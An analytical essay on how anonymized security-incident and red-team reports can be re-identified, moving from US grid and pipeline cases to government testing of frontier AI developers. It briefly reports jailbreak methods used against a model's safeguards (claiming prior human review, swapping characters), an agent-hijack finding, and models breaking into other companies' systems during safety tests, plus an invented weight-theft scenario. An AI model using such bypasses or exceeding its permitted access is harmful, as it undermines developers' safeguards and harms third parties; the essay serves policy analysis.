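A rough date for the pipeline attack was already public. In December 2019, the US Coast Guard had described a ransomware attack that halted operations at a facility for more than 30 hours, also without naming the victim. *Assessment of Ransomware Event at U.S. Pipeline Operator*, by the industrial cybersecurity company Dragos, concludes that the Coast Guard and CISA described the same attack. Two days after CISA's alert, WaterISAC's *Assessment on AA20-049A, Report of Ransomware Impacting Pipeline Operations* (2020) reported the match to water utilities.

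Anyone who combined the two texts learned that the attack had happened by December 2019 and that the ransomware was Ryuk, a well-known kind. They also learned that the Coast Guard had been involved, which probably means that the facility, unlike most compressor stations, was connected with a port or waterway.

Two texts can each be reasonably safe alone but identify the organization when combined. Suppose 40 operators fit one description and 30 fit the other, but only two fit both. Someone who reads both texts has narrowed the anonymity set to two. To prevent this, an editor would have to check a draft against everything that other agencies, the press and the company itself have already published, and even then a later publication could help identify the company.

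The similarities Dragos lists are a malicious link, lost readings on Windows systems and outages of roughly similar length. They are not strong evidence by themselves, since many ransomware attacks would fit. Dragos was confident mainly because several sources had confirmed the match. It didn't name the operator, so the public learned that two anonymous victims were the same company but not which one.

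### Elimination

The second case began with an entry in the Department of Energy's (DOE) public table of power disturbances. It listed a "cyber event" that interrupted grid operations from 9 a.m. until nearly 7 p.m. on March 5, 2019, in Los Angeles and Kern counties in California, Salt Lake County in Utah, and Converse County in Wyoming. Sobczak (2019), in *‘Cyber event’ disrupted U.S. grid networks*, pointed out that relatively few organizations would cover all four counties. The regional grid-monitoring body confirmed to him that a single organization was involved.

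That left reporters with a short list of candidates, and they could ask each one. E&E News, the energy news service Sobczak wrote for, soon had denials from all three organizations on the list: Peak Reliability, which monitored the western transmission grid; the Western Area Power Administration, a federal seller of electricity; and Berkshire Hathaway Energy, which owns utilities in the region. All three denials were true, and each one shortened the list.

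Alrich (2019), in *Some clarity, but also a deeper mystery*, went through the same exercise. Alrich is a power-grid security consultant who knows the industry well, but after the denials he had "no possibilities that I know of". The victim was sPower, a wind and solar company based in Salt Lake City. It had never been on his list, which was mostly organizations that deliver power or oversee its delivery.

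He had briefly considered a California renewable energy business owned by Berkshire Hathaway, but set it aside partly because a DOE official had said that the event did not affect generation. The official evidently meant that no power station had stopped producing electricity. The sites that lost contact with their control centre were wind and solar farms. The official's accurate statement had helped lead an expert away from the right kind of company, which kept sPower from being identified for a while, though probably unintentionally.

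Elimination therefore works only if the list of candidates is complete. It would be hard to list every organization with equipment in those four counties, but anyone can list the candidates when an agency tests every member of a small, well-known group.

In September 2019, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), the nonprofit that sets and enforces security standards for the US power grid, posted a "Lesson Learned" about the incident without naming the company. Sobczak (2019), in *Report reveals play-by-play of first U.S. grid cyberattack*, linked the document to the March 5 event. According to NERC, an attacker had used a known flaw to make the company's firewalls restart repeatedly for about ten hours, so a small control centre kept losing contact with several generation sites for up to five minutes at a time. A NERC spokeswoman called such documents "an anonymized resource".

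In hindsight, the public facts were nearly enough to identify the company. They described a company with a control centre, several small generation sites and equipment in the four counties. sPower had its headquarters and control centre in Salt Lake City, a wind farm at Glenrock in Converse County and a solar project at Lancaster in Los Angeles County. Someone with a good list of wind and solar owners could probably have found it, although the reporters used a different method.

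### Public records

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request documents from a federal agency, which must release them unless an exemption applies. On October 31, 2019, *First-of-a-kind U.S. grid cyberattack hit wind, solar* (Sobczak, 2019) named sPower on the basis of documents that E&E News had obtained through FOIA. DOE, NERC, the regional body and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees NERC, had all declined to name the company, but DOE's own files contained the name.

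An online archive has the form that sPower submitted, DOE's *Electric Emergency Incident and Disturbance Report*. It lists the company's name and street address, followed by the same four counties as the public table. DOE promises on the form to withhold the narrative in the second part as far as the law allows, but the company's name is in the first part.

A request for the names of companies that CISA has tested would face more obstacles. sPower had to file its report, while CISA's private clients volunteer for testing. FOIA exempts confidential business information, and a 2002 law exempts some security information that companies give the government voluntarily. Anonymity still depends on which laws cover each copy of the document. CISA also tests government bodies such as Organization A, and many American water utilities are publicly owned. State records laws may apply directly to those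 organizations, although these laws often have their own security exemptions.

### Leaks

On January 25, 2019, NERC filed notice of a $10 million penalty against an unnamed utility. Public Citizen's *FERC Should Require Naming the Utility Facing a Record Penalty* counts 127 violations of the security standards between 2015 and 2018. NERC had blacked out much of the public notice, according to SecurityWeek, but by the following week E&E News and the Wall Street Journal had reported that the company was Duke Energy, one of the largest power companies in the country.

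E&E News' *Duke agreed to pay record fine for lax security* identified the company through people in the industry. Regulators wanted to keep the name secret because Duke might find further gaps while it overhauled its defences. E&E News published it because its sources said that Duke had already improved. The same article names Pacific Gas & Electric as the company behind the previous record, a $2.7 million penalty.

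Redaction can't prevent a leak by someone who already knows the name. For a penalty like this one, that includes people at the company, NERC, FERC and probably some outside lawyers and consultants. If 50 people know the name and each has a 1% chance of telling a reporter, there is a 39% chance that at least one of them will. The record fine probably also made a leak more likely, since it was a sign of a large company and gave reporters a reason to make calls. A leak is also harder to judge than a document. Readers of the Duke story had to trust anonymous sources, although two newsrooms reported the same name.

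### Did the penalty dispute lead to more publication?

Requests for the names of penalized utilities were accumulating before the Duke case. Michael Mabee, who has spent years asking for them, sued FERC in 2019. He states under oath in *Fifth Declaration of Michael Mabee* (2025) that NERC stopped naming violators of its security standards in July 2010. For years afterwards, NERC filed a public version of each penalty notice and a separate version with the violator's name for the regulator, according to FERC's *Emergency Motion to Amend Order* (2021).

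Mabee's January 2019 request covered 1,384 unnamed companies. Some must be repeats, since NERC's register of grid companies listed only 1,744 organizations in late 2024. By his count, FERC has released 141 names and refused 1,349 in response to the requests in his lawsuit, so he has received about one in ten.

Some of these decisions follow no obvious rule. On July 6, 2010, NERC filed two notices about violations of the same standard, which covers staff training and access. NERC said in both that the company had fixed the problem. FERC gave Mabee one of the names in 2019 and refused him the other in 2021. When FERC (2020) rejected one of the appeals for names, it acknowledged that it had released identities for some requests and withheld them for others.

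According to Mabee, FERC holds that the names are protected infrastructure information and that releasing them could endanger people. He replies that the companies fixed all the violations more than five years ago, and most of them more than ten years ago. He also argues that terrorists would learn more from NERC's public register of grid companies. His point about age is good, but the comparison with the register is weaker because the register doesn't identify which companies had poor security. In its *Defendant's Corrected Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024), FERC asked the court to rule in its favour without a trial. The court had not ruled by January 2025.

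Meanwhile, the staffs of FERC and NERC tried to settle the matter themselves. FERC (2019) announced their proposal in August 2019, noting an "unprecedented number" of FOIA requests since 2018. FERC's *Joint Staff White Paper on Notices of Penalty* (2019) proposed to publish the violator's name, the standard it had violated and the size of the penalty, and to keep everything else confidential. This would have largely reversed the existing practice of publishing details of the violation but withholding the name.

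According to a statement attached to a closing notice from FERC (2019), apparently in the $10 million case, naming the offender under the existing system could also reveal the weaknesses that the notice described, but the name would do less harm if the description stayed secret.

In a second paper, in September 2020, the two staffs dropped the proposal. They decided that NERC should file its notices of security violations entirely as confidential documents and that neither body would publish redacted versions any more. The public therefore didn't get the names and also lost the details. Under the old system, for example, readers could learn that an unnamed western utility had agreed to pay $2.1 million over violations going back to 2009, as Sobczak reported in September 2019.

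So the dispute ended with less being published. The requests for names probably contributed, since FERC had given them as the background to its first paper. If every anonymized notice can lead to a successful search for the name, an agency can stop the searches by not publishing notices. FERC still publishes some anonymized material. FERC (2023), for example, gives power companies and the public a summary of the lessons from a year of cybersecurity audits.

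### What does a total reveal about five companies?

An aggregate report leaves out details that identify individual companies, but it can still reveal a good deal if readers know which companies it covers. A reader who knows only that two exercises failed at the 17 nuclear plants named for 2022, though, could give each plant at most a 12% chance of having had a failure, which is weak evidence against any one of them.

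The same kind of statement is much more damaging with five companies. Suppose a government tests five well-known companies and publishes only that its team breached three of them. Each company then has a 60% chance of being one of the three. If a company that kept the team out says so and readers believe it, the chance for each of the other four rises to 75%, because three of them were breached. Once the other successful company also speaks up, the chance for the last three is 100%. Readers can now identify every breached company, even though the government named none and the two successful companies spoke only about themselves.

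The table gives the chance that each company that has stayed silent was breached, depending on how many successful companies have spoken.

| Breached, out of five | Nobody has spoken | One has | Two have | Three have | Four have |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| **1** | 20% | 25% | 33% | 50% | 100% |
| **2** | 40% | 50% | 67% | 100% | |
| **3** | 60% | 75% | 100% | | |
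| **4** | 80% | 100% | | | |
| **5** | 100% | | | | |

When five companies are tested, a total of zero or five reveals every company's result. The companies may be happy with a total of zero breaches. But if the government also reports how many companies noticed the intruders, a zero for that count is as bad as naming all five.

#### Timing

When a government updates its totals, readers can work out a single company's result by subtraction. Suppose the government reports in June that testers breached two of four companies, and in December that they breached three of five. The company that joined the programme in between was breached. Readers can identify it if they know who joined, and the company may have announced that itself to get credit for volunteering.

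The timing of a case report can also help identify the organization. If an agency publishes a few weeks after a test, staff and contractors can connect the text with odd events they have just seen at work. A company that suddenly replaces its login system may also attract attention. Waiting a year or two makes these connections harder to draw, and combining several years of tests in one total makes them harder still. However, these delays mean that everyone learns about the security flaws later.

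#### Prior suspicion

The table assumes that readers suspect all five companies equally, which they rarely would. Suppose the testers breached exactly one company. Suppose also that before the report, readers gave one company a 50% chance of being breached, perhaps because of bad press, gave the other four a 10% chance each, and treated the five results as independent.

There are five ways for exactly one company to have been breached. The chance that only the suspected company was breached is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.328. For each of the other four, the chance that it was the only one breached is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.036. The suspected company accounts for 0.328 of the total of 0.474, so its probability rises from 50% to about 69%. The probability for each of the others falls from 10% to about 8%.

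If the testers had breached three companies instead, the probability that the suspected company was among them would rise to 93%, and for each of the others to 52%. A published total therefore tends to confirm a company's existing reputation, and the company can't respond without giving up its anonymity. In the case with one breach, readers who assumed the suspected company was the one breached would be wrong about three times in ten.

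### Why silence gives companies away

The successful companies in the example have good reason to speak, because customers currently give each of them a 60% chance of having failed, and one sentence would clear them. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom independently showed that if companies can prove how good they are, then under certain conditions all of them will, except perhaps the very worst, whose quality customers can infer from their silence. Economists call this result unravelling.

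This takes one round if the results are pass or fail, and several if they are grades. Suppose five companies have scores of 1 to 5, and customers assume that a silent company has the average score, 3. The companies that scored 4 and 5 gain by publishing their scores. The silent companies now average 2, so the one that scored 3 publishes too. The remaining two average 1.5, so the one that scored 2 also publishes, and everyone can work out that the last company scored 1.

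The result depends on four main conditions:

- a company can prove its score and can't get away with lying about it;
- publishing the score costs the company little;
- outsiders know that the company has a score;
- outsiders notice when a company stays silent, and assume the worst.

Among the organizations that volunteer for CISA's tests, the third condition usually fails. Hardly anyone knows which companies CISA has tested, so a tested company that says nothing looks like the thousands that were never tested. The condition also failed in the sPower case. Three organizations denied being the victim, but nobody drew any conclusion from sPower's silence because nobody had thought to ask it. A government removes this protection as soon as it announces a programme for five named companies.

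The other conditions are less certain. A company that passed could show its private report to important customers, which would be better proof than a press release. But it might hesitate to boast, because that could provoke hackers, and its lawyers would worry about a break-in the following month. Customers may also not notice which companies have kept quiet. Unravelling could therefore stop halfway, with one successful company speaking and each of the other four left with a 75% chance of having failed.

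A government could try to prevent this by making the companies promise, before the tests, never to disclose their results. All five may prefer silence then, because each fears it might fail. Once the results are in, the successful ones would have good reason to refuse. But the promise would also stop a company from answering a customer or insurer who has a good reason to ask, and it wouldn't bind a source who talks to a reporter.

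### Can statistical rules protect a small group?

Statisticians have long had to publish figures about people and businesses without identifying any of them, and some of their rules would also work for publishing security test results.

#### Hiding in a crowd

In 1998 the computer scientists Pierangela Samarati and Latanya Sweeney proposed k-anonymity, a rule that every combination of identifying traits that appears in a set of records must fit at least k of those records. An agency could adapt this to case reports with k = 10 by checking that at least ten real organizations fit the description it wants to print. If the description fits only four large water utilities in one state, the agency could name a region instead of the state, or leave out the size.

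This rule would be a useful check for CISA, but while it hides which record belongs to whom, it may not hide what the records contain. If ten utilities fit a description and the testers breached all ten, a reader learns that each one was breached without having to tell them apart. The same problem arises in the example where the testers breached all five companies.

A stricter version of the rule requires each group to contain several different results. This prevents readers from being certain of any one organization's result, but they can still strongly suspect it. If the testers breached nine of the ten utilities, the group contains both results, breached and not breached, yet each utility has a 90% chance of having been breached.

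#### Minimum cell sizes

Statistical agencies also don't publish figures that rest on too few people or companies. A common minimum for business data is three companies, because if a figure covered only two, each could work out the other's share. Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, is stricter and doesn't allow patient counts from 1 to 10 to be published. When an agency hides one number in a table, it often has to hide a second, because readers could otherwise find the first by subtracting the other numbers from the total.

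Rules that set a minimum group size would block almost any reporting on five companies, though they would remove little from a report on 143 assessments, where CISA could combine a few small sectors and publish the rest. Under a minimum of ten, the agency couldn't publish any result for the five. Under a minimum of three, it could describe all five together but couldn't say how many were breached, because any split of five into two groups leaves one with two members or fewer. Some rules would allow the figure if one group is empty, since they treat zeros as harmless, but saying that none or all of the five were breached reveals every company's result.

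#### Random noise

An agency can also deliberately publish a slightly inaccurate number. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, mathematically limits how much a reader can learn about any one member of a group from a published figure. To provide this guarantee for a count, the agency can add noise, a random number drawn from the Laplace distribution that is usually close to zero and equally likely to be positive or negative. The agency chooses a privacy setting, ε, and a smaller ε gives more privacy but adds more noise.

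At ε = 1, the published figure can multiply readers' odds that a given company was breached by at most 2.7, as long as they treat the companies' results as independent. Readers who had thought a breach 50% likely could come to think it at most 73% likely. Unlike the rules about crowds and cell sizes, this guarantee holds whatever else readers know, even the results of the other four companies.

The noise has a standard deviation, or typical size, of √2/ε, which is about 1.4 when ε is 1, regardless of the size of the group. For CISA's 143 assessments in fiscal 2023, an error of 1.4 organizations is about one percentage point. The published count would be within three of the true count 95% of the time, an error that is trivial compared with the other problems with CISA's percentages.

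With only five companies, the same noise makes the count unreliable, because 1.4 companies is 28% of the group. If the testers breached three and the agency rounded the noisy figure to a whole number, it would publish the correct count only 39% of the time. It would be off by two or more 22% of the time, and could report six breached companies in a group of five.

Reducing the noise weakens the protection. With a standard deviation of 0.3, the rounded count would be right about nine times in ten. But this requires a setting of about 4.7, at which the published figure could multiply the odds against a company by about 110. Readers who had given a company a 10% chance could then raise it to 92%. Publishing more than once also weakens the protection, because the factors multiply. If the government published two figures about the same results at a setting of 1, each with fresh noise, the limit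 would rise from 2.7 to 7.4.

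## Could frontier AI developers stay anonymous?

There are about five frontier AI developers, and rules that hide one organization among many work badly for a group that small. How well a government could hide which company it tested depends on how many companies readers would suspect and how much the agency publishes about that company.

### How many candidates are there?

No official list of frontier AI developers exists, but three published lists come close.

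In May 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's unit for testing AI models, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, so The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* counts five companies. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* calls the five "every major U.S. frontier AI lab", although Meta isn't among them.

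*'Robust Internal Control'* (NDTV Profit, 2026) names the six companies that signed a voluntary White House accord on September 29, 2026. Earlier that year, four companies took part in a joint assessment by METR, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. METR published the results in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

| List | Companies | Anonymity set |
|---|---|---|
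| **Testing agreement with CAISI** | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI | 5 |
| **White House accord** | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | 6 |
| **METR's exercise** | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI | 4 |

Seven companies appear on at least one list, and only Anthropic, Google and OpenAI appear on all three. Each developer also knows whether a report is about it, so it has one fewer candidate to consider than the public does.

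The number of possible companies falls quickly if a report includes details from more than one list. "A company that signed the accord but has no testing agreement with CAISI" could only be Meta or Nvidia. "A company that signed the accord, has a testing agreement and did not take part in METR's exercise" could only be xAI. An editor might consider each fact harmless because the companies or the government announced it.

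A government could enlarge the group of companies that a finding might be about by testing smaller AI companies as well. The White House seems to be doing the opposite in its model-testing programme. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of August 4 reports that many companies with less advanced systems will probably be left out. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports that smaller developers are unhappy about the secrecy. Adding twenty companies would make the largest ones somewhat harder to identify if readers couldn't tell from the text how capable the tested company's models were.

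### Governments test models, not developers' networks

A government can ask whether an AI model would help somebody break into a network, or whether somebody could break into the developer's network and steal the model. CISA's red-team assessments are designed for questions like the second, while the current agreements with developers deal with what the models can do. This difference is easy to miss because developers also use "red-teaming" for attempts to get around a model's safeguards.

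CAISI says it has completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often give it versions with few or no safeguards, so that its scientists can see what a model can do when it doesn't refuse. The agreements also allow tests in classified settings.

Rozen and Godoy's *Factbox-What we know about US stress tests of Google, xAI and Microsoft* lists the risks that interest CAISI, such as cyberattacks on American infrastructure and help with chemical or biological weapons. It also reports some results. Anthropic said testers got around its safeguards by claiming that a human had already reviewed a request, or by swapping characters in the text, and that it had since fixed both problems. OpenAI said CAISI's work had revealed weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. An attacker could have taken control of the systems the agent could reach and impersonated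 the user on other websites. CyberScoop reports that the attack worked half the time.

The ChatGPT Agent finding most resembles an ordinary break-in, but the victim would have been one of OpenAI's customers. It doesn't show whether an intruder could have reached OpenAI's model weights. Both companies announced these findings under their own names.

#### The August framework

An executive order of June 2026 told federal agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026). The White House finished the accompanying framework in August. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the tests measure whether a model can carry out cyberattacks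 and that developers can decline to take part. Those that take part may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other partners.

One reported provision concerns theft. According to Axios' unnamed sources, developers would have to limit their employees' access to a model during the review, keep it in a high-security environment and log everyone who uses it. Axios doesn't report that anyone would test these protections by attacking them.

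Outsiders can't check which companies the framework covers, because the White House doesn't plan to publish it, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of September 9 reported that the companies that saw the final version in early August weren't allowed to scan or photograph it. That version contained no process for reporting incidents to the public. One source described its definition of a covered model as the government telling developers that they will know one when they make one, so outsiders can't use the definition to identify the companies that qualify.

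The government is also vague about who has joined. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and helps protect military networks, has a central role in the framework. Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* reports that Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, did not identify the companies the agency was talking to or say whether any of them had given it an unreleased model.

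A secret list of participants would stop outsiders from drawing conclusions from a company's silence, but outsiders can make a good guess at which frontier AI developers are on the list. CAISI has published the names of its partners, and *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft among the companies that reviewed the framework at the White House.

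#### No published break-in

No government appears to have published the results of a red-team assessment of a frontier AI developer's own network. Such assessments may still have happened, since an agency could give its findings only to the company.

US agencies do identify developers in other security warnings. In their September 2026 advisory on distillation, CISA, the NSA and the FBI identified variants of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok as targets, according to MeriTalk's *CISA, NSA, FBI Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Targeting US Models*. Those model names identify the developers as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. But the agencies were accusing Chinese companies of copying the models' abilities, and didn't rank or grade the American developers' defences. A developer could accept being named as a victim but still object to being named for failing a test.

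### An invented developer

Suppose CISA did test a developer and wrote a case report in its usual style. The following account is invented, including the developer:

> CISA assessed a frontier AI developer at the developer's request. The developer keeps the weights of its most capable model private and trains its models mainly on other companies' chips. Its main business is selling AI models, and it isn't part of a larger company. It rents much of its computing from outside cloud suppliers, employs several thousand people and has never published the weights of a language model. The red team phished a contractor, found a storage key in a shared folder and used it to begin copying a two-terabyte file of model weights. A monitoring tool raised a medium-severity alert, but an analyst closed it because researchers often move files of that size.

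Most of the details in the first paragraph are publicly known facts about real companies, so a reader can compare them with the seven companies on the three lists.

| Detail added | Companies that still fit | Number |
|---|---|---|
| **A frontier AI developer** | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | 7 |
| **Keeps its best model's weights private** | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI | 6 |
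| **Trains mainly on other companies' chips** | Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI | 5 |
| **Mainly sells AI models and isn't part of a larger company** | Anthropic, OpenAI | 2 |
| **Rents much of its computing** | Anthropic, OpenAI | 2 |
| **Employs several thousand people** | Anthropic, OpenAI | 2 |
| **Has never published a language model's weights** | Anthropic | 1 |

The description excludes Nvidia, which publishes the weights of its leading models, and Google, which trains on chips of its own design. It also excludes Meta and Microsoft, which have other main businesses, and xAI, which belongs to SpaceX. The last detail excludes OpenAI, which published the weights of two smaller models in 2025. If CISA had written instead that the developer had published some weights, the description would fit only OpenAI. The break-in is hypothetical, so neither version is evidence about the real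 companies.

The details about cloud suppliers and staff numbers rule nobody out here because they apply to both remaining companies. How much a detail reveals depends on the other details published with it. For example, "trains mainly on its own chips" fits both Google and Nvidia, but together with "keeps its best model's weights private" it identifies Google.

Some facts that an editor might add without much thought would be just as revealing. In spring 2026, the Pentagon agreed with seven companies to use their AI on its classified networks. Anthropic was not among them, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access*. If CISA mentioned that the invented developer supplied those networks, it would rule out Anthropic. Readers who had already narrowed the field to Anthropic and OpenAI would then conclude that the developer was OpenAI.

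Publishing a developer's stated security level is even riskier, because companies use their own labels. Anthropic, for example, calls one set of safeguards ASL-3, short for AI Safety Level 3. Writing that the red team had beaten "the organization's ASL-3 controls" would therefore identify Anthropic. An editor could instead describe the kind of attacker the controls were meant to stop, such as a well-organized criminal group.

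The size of the stolen file could also help a rival identify the developer. If each learned number in the model takes up two bytes, a two-terabyte file holds about a trillion of them. Developers often keep the total secret, but competitors estimate it for each other's models, and one might recognize the figure. CISA routinely publishes exact numbers of this kind in its case reports.

#### What is left after the cuts?

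An editor who removed all these details might end up with this:

> A red team phished a contractor for a company that trains AI models. It found a storage key in a shared folder and began copying a large file of model weights. A monitoring tool raised an alert, but an analyst closed it because staff often move files of that size.

Defenders lose very little, because they can protect their systems without knowing who makes the company's chips. They can still search their shared folders for keys, limit the number of accounts that can read a complete set of weights, and require staff to register large transfers in advance. An analyst can then check whether anyone approved the transfer that set off the alert. A two-terabyte transfer takes about four and a half hours at one gigabit per second, so an analyst who checked promptly would have time to stop it.

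The public loses much more. Many companies train AI models, most of which would do little harm if stolen, so a reader of the shortened account can't tell whether the intruder almost stole a model that is dangerously good at hacking or one that sorts customer complaints.

The broader wording also hides a company's identity only if readers believe that CISA tests many kinds of AI company. If they know that it has tested only five leading developers, they can tell that "a company that trains AI models" is one of those five.

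A flaw in a cloud supplier's system would be harder to describe without exposing the developer. The supplier's other customers would need to know who the supplier is, and that could narrow the possible developers to one or two. Even a private warning to those customers would give several more people enough information to guess the developer.

An anecdote about a real developer can be useful with almost no identifying detail. The Washington Times (2024) quotes Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, a company that had studied AI risks for the State Department. He described a security official at an unnamed developer who wasn't worried about Chinese theft because no Chinese model resembled the developer's own. This reasoning is poor because a spy service that steals a model doesn't need to reveal it. Staff at any developer can check whether they have made the same assumption. But the story is second-hand,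 and outsiders can't ask the developer whether it is true without knowing its name.

### METR's joint report

The closest trial of joint reporting on frontier developers didn't try to hide which companies took part. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR set out the idea of assessing each company separately and combining the results into a public assessment of the whole industry. It ran the pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between February 16 and March 16, 2026. The resulting public report is more than 300 pages long, according to Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that helped negotiate the agreements.

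METR studied risks from the AI systems that companies use internally, rather than from outside intruders, but an agency could use a similar procedure for a security test:

1. Each company gave METR access to internal models and answered questions about matters that weren't public.
2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company approved the non-public information about itself that METR could disclose.
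4. METR wrote one public report about the industry, which the companies had no right to approve.

Companies could control the publication of their secrets but not of METR's conclusions. METR sent them a draft a week before the planned publication date to notify them, not to seek their approval, which it had needed under some earlier arrangements. Afterwards, it made small edits for accuracy or to add information. CISA's phrase "in coordination with the assessed organization" is less clear because it doesn't specify who makes the final decision.

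#### Leaving without a trace

METR is unusually frank about the terms it gave participating companies. Any company could withdraw silently, for any reason, until it had approved some non-public information for the report. Those that stayed could redact or anonymize non-public information about themselves. METR noted a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, which it acknowledges was a subjective judgement. It also says that some interesting supporting details were removed without any note.

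Letting companies leave silently partly solves the problem of staying anonymous in a small group. METR named only the companies that completed the process, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company had started it. Microsoft and xAI are missing from the report, but either could have declined an invitation or never received one. Nothing suggests that any company left.

For a security test, though, the published result could be worthless if companies can leave without the report disclosing it. Suppose six companies agree to a test, the red team reaches the model weights at two of them, and both leave. The agency could then truthfully report that none of the four participants had lost its weights, and readers wouldn't know that a third of the original companies had failed. The agency could reduce this problem by letting companies leave only before the test starts, or by publishing how many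 left without naming them.

Being able to leave gives companies influence even if none of them do. METR says that it depends on good relationships with companies and that this affected the design of the pilot and smaller decisions, such as which redactions to challenge. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that mattered little to its main assessment. A reader argued in a comment on METR's post that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. This is probably truer of frontier developers than of the organizations that CISA tests. CISA can replace a water utility that withdraws with another from its waiting list, but losing one of four frontier developers would shrink the group by a quarter.

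#### Can a break-in fit this format?

METR also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies, which was possible because its main question was about the whole industry. A red-team assessment gives each company its own result, and the natural summary is a count of how many failed. If the participants were named, that count would prompt readers to make the five-company calculation.

Anonymizing individual findings wouldn't help much either. If METR attributes a fact to "one participant", the public has four candidates, and each of the other three companies has only three because it can rule itself out. A second fact about the same participant could narrow the list further. So the format protects the details of what a company disclosed better than it hides which company did badly.

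METR published one set of findings under a company's name. An Anthropic employee had separately arranged for METR to run a red-team exercise inside the company, and METR included the findings with the other information from Anthropic. This shows that a frontier developer may agree to a named report on an adversarial test. But the exercise was part of METR's study of internal AI systems, and Anthropic's staff had proposed it, so it is only weak evidence of how a company would respond to publicity about a successful break-in.

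### The UK institute's code names

The British government has published results from its tests of AI models both with and without names. In May 2024, its AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, published results for five publicly available models that it called Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow. Readers could compare the models' scores without learning which company made each one.

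Developers could stay only partly anonymous. The institute reported that all five models were vulnerable to basic jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards, so anyone who knew which five models it had tested knew this result for each. Someone with access to the models could also have run similar tests and tried to match the scores to the colours.

The institute soon began naming developers. In November 2024, it and its American counterpart published their joint evaluation of an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. By 2026, naming had become ordinary. The institute judged Anthropic's Mythos substantially more capable of cyberattacks than any model it had tested before, according to The Next Web (2026). Developers also publicize the institute's work. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI described how the institute had tested safeguards in GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent,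 with access to internal policy guidance and versions of the models without guardrails.

This is a good argument against the claim that developers will cooperate with government testers only if their names stay secret. The claim may still be true of network tests, because the two kinds of result affect a developer differently. A finding that a model is exceptionally good at hacking may alarm the public, but it also makes the model more attractive to professional network defenders. A finding that an intruder had copied the model's weights is very unlikely to impress any customer.

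Some problems also take longer to fix than others. A developer can protect every user of its online service at once by changing a safeguard on its own servers, but reorganizing who has access to the model's weights may take months and interfere with research.

Code names might work better for networks than they did for models, since outsiders can't lawfully repeat a break-in to find out which company is Red. But CISA would have to avoid describing Red's computers, cloud arrangements and staff, or readers could identify the company from those details.

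### Would anonymity protect developers only from headlines?

A sceptic could argue that hiding a frontier developer's name is pointless. Rivals hire each other's employees and use many of the same suppliers, so they hear about unusual events. A foreign intelligence service that wants model weights is probably watching all the leading companies already. On this view, anonymity hides the name only from journalists and their readers.

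Withholding a developer's name gives it little protection against attackers. Suppose a report describes a weakness that one of seven companies hasn't repaired. An attacker who tries the companies one by one will find the right one after four attempts on average, compared with about 500 if the report concerned one of 1,000 similar water utilities. A spy service can easily make four attempts, so the safety of the model weights depends on whether the developer has repaired the weakness and whether the report explains how to exploit it. Withholding the name could do harm if editors relied on it and published more of the method.

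Even if readers can guess which developer a finding describes, some of them need proof before they act. An attacker loses little by acting on a guess that is right half the time, but a newspaper that printed the same guess would risk a lawsuit, and a business customer would hesitate to cancel an important contract over it. Legislators could question all seven companies, but they couldn't easily demand that one of them explain a failure. Anonymity therefore protects a developer from headlines, lost customers and political pressure. A board deciding whether to volunteer would take those risks seriously, so this protection may be what makes a test possible.

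Anonymity protects a frontier developer least from intelligence services, which could do the most damage with stolen weights, and most from the customers and legislators who could push it to improve. Withholding a water utility's name at least makes an attacker's work much harder, but the main benefit of withholding a frontier developer's name is that the company is more willing to be tested.

Leaving the company unnamed also hurts the other developers. If a government reports that one of seven companies lost its weights in a test, the other six will face questions about it. Their truthful denials could still identify the tested company, but only after days of speculation about its competitors.

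Developers might not insist on anonymity. Nolan reports that in August 2026 Meta became the third major developer, after Anthropic and OpenAI, to disclose that one of its models had broken into another company's systems during a safety test. The companies admitted these embarrassing security failures under their own names. But each incident had an outside victim that could have gone public first. If a developer said nothing after a private test, there would be much less risk of someone else revealing what happened.

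## What could a government publish about AI developers' security?

A government that tests frontier AI developers doesn't have to publish its results as case reports. Suppose a red team attacks five developers and reaches the model weights at three of them. The government could then publish:

- technical lessons only, such as advice to search shared folders for storage keys, with no count and no account of a case;
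- a pooled result, which combines the five developers with 15 cloud, chip and data-centre companies and gives one total for all 20;
- a joint statement that the tested developers did or did not all meet a stated standard;
- named results, which it holds back until each developer has repaired its faults;
- a public notice of which developers it tested, when, and whether they have fixed the faults, while the full report stays private.

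A government's choice of what to publish depends on how much of it defenders elsewhere could use, how much the public would learn, how easily readers could work out which developers failed, and whether developers would still agree to the tests.

### Testing banks and publishing only the lessons

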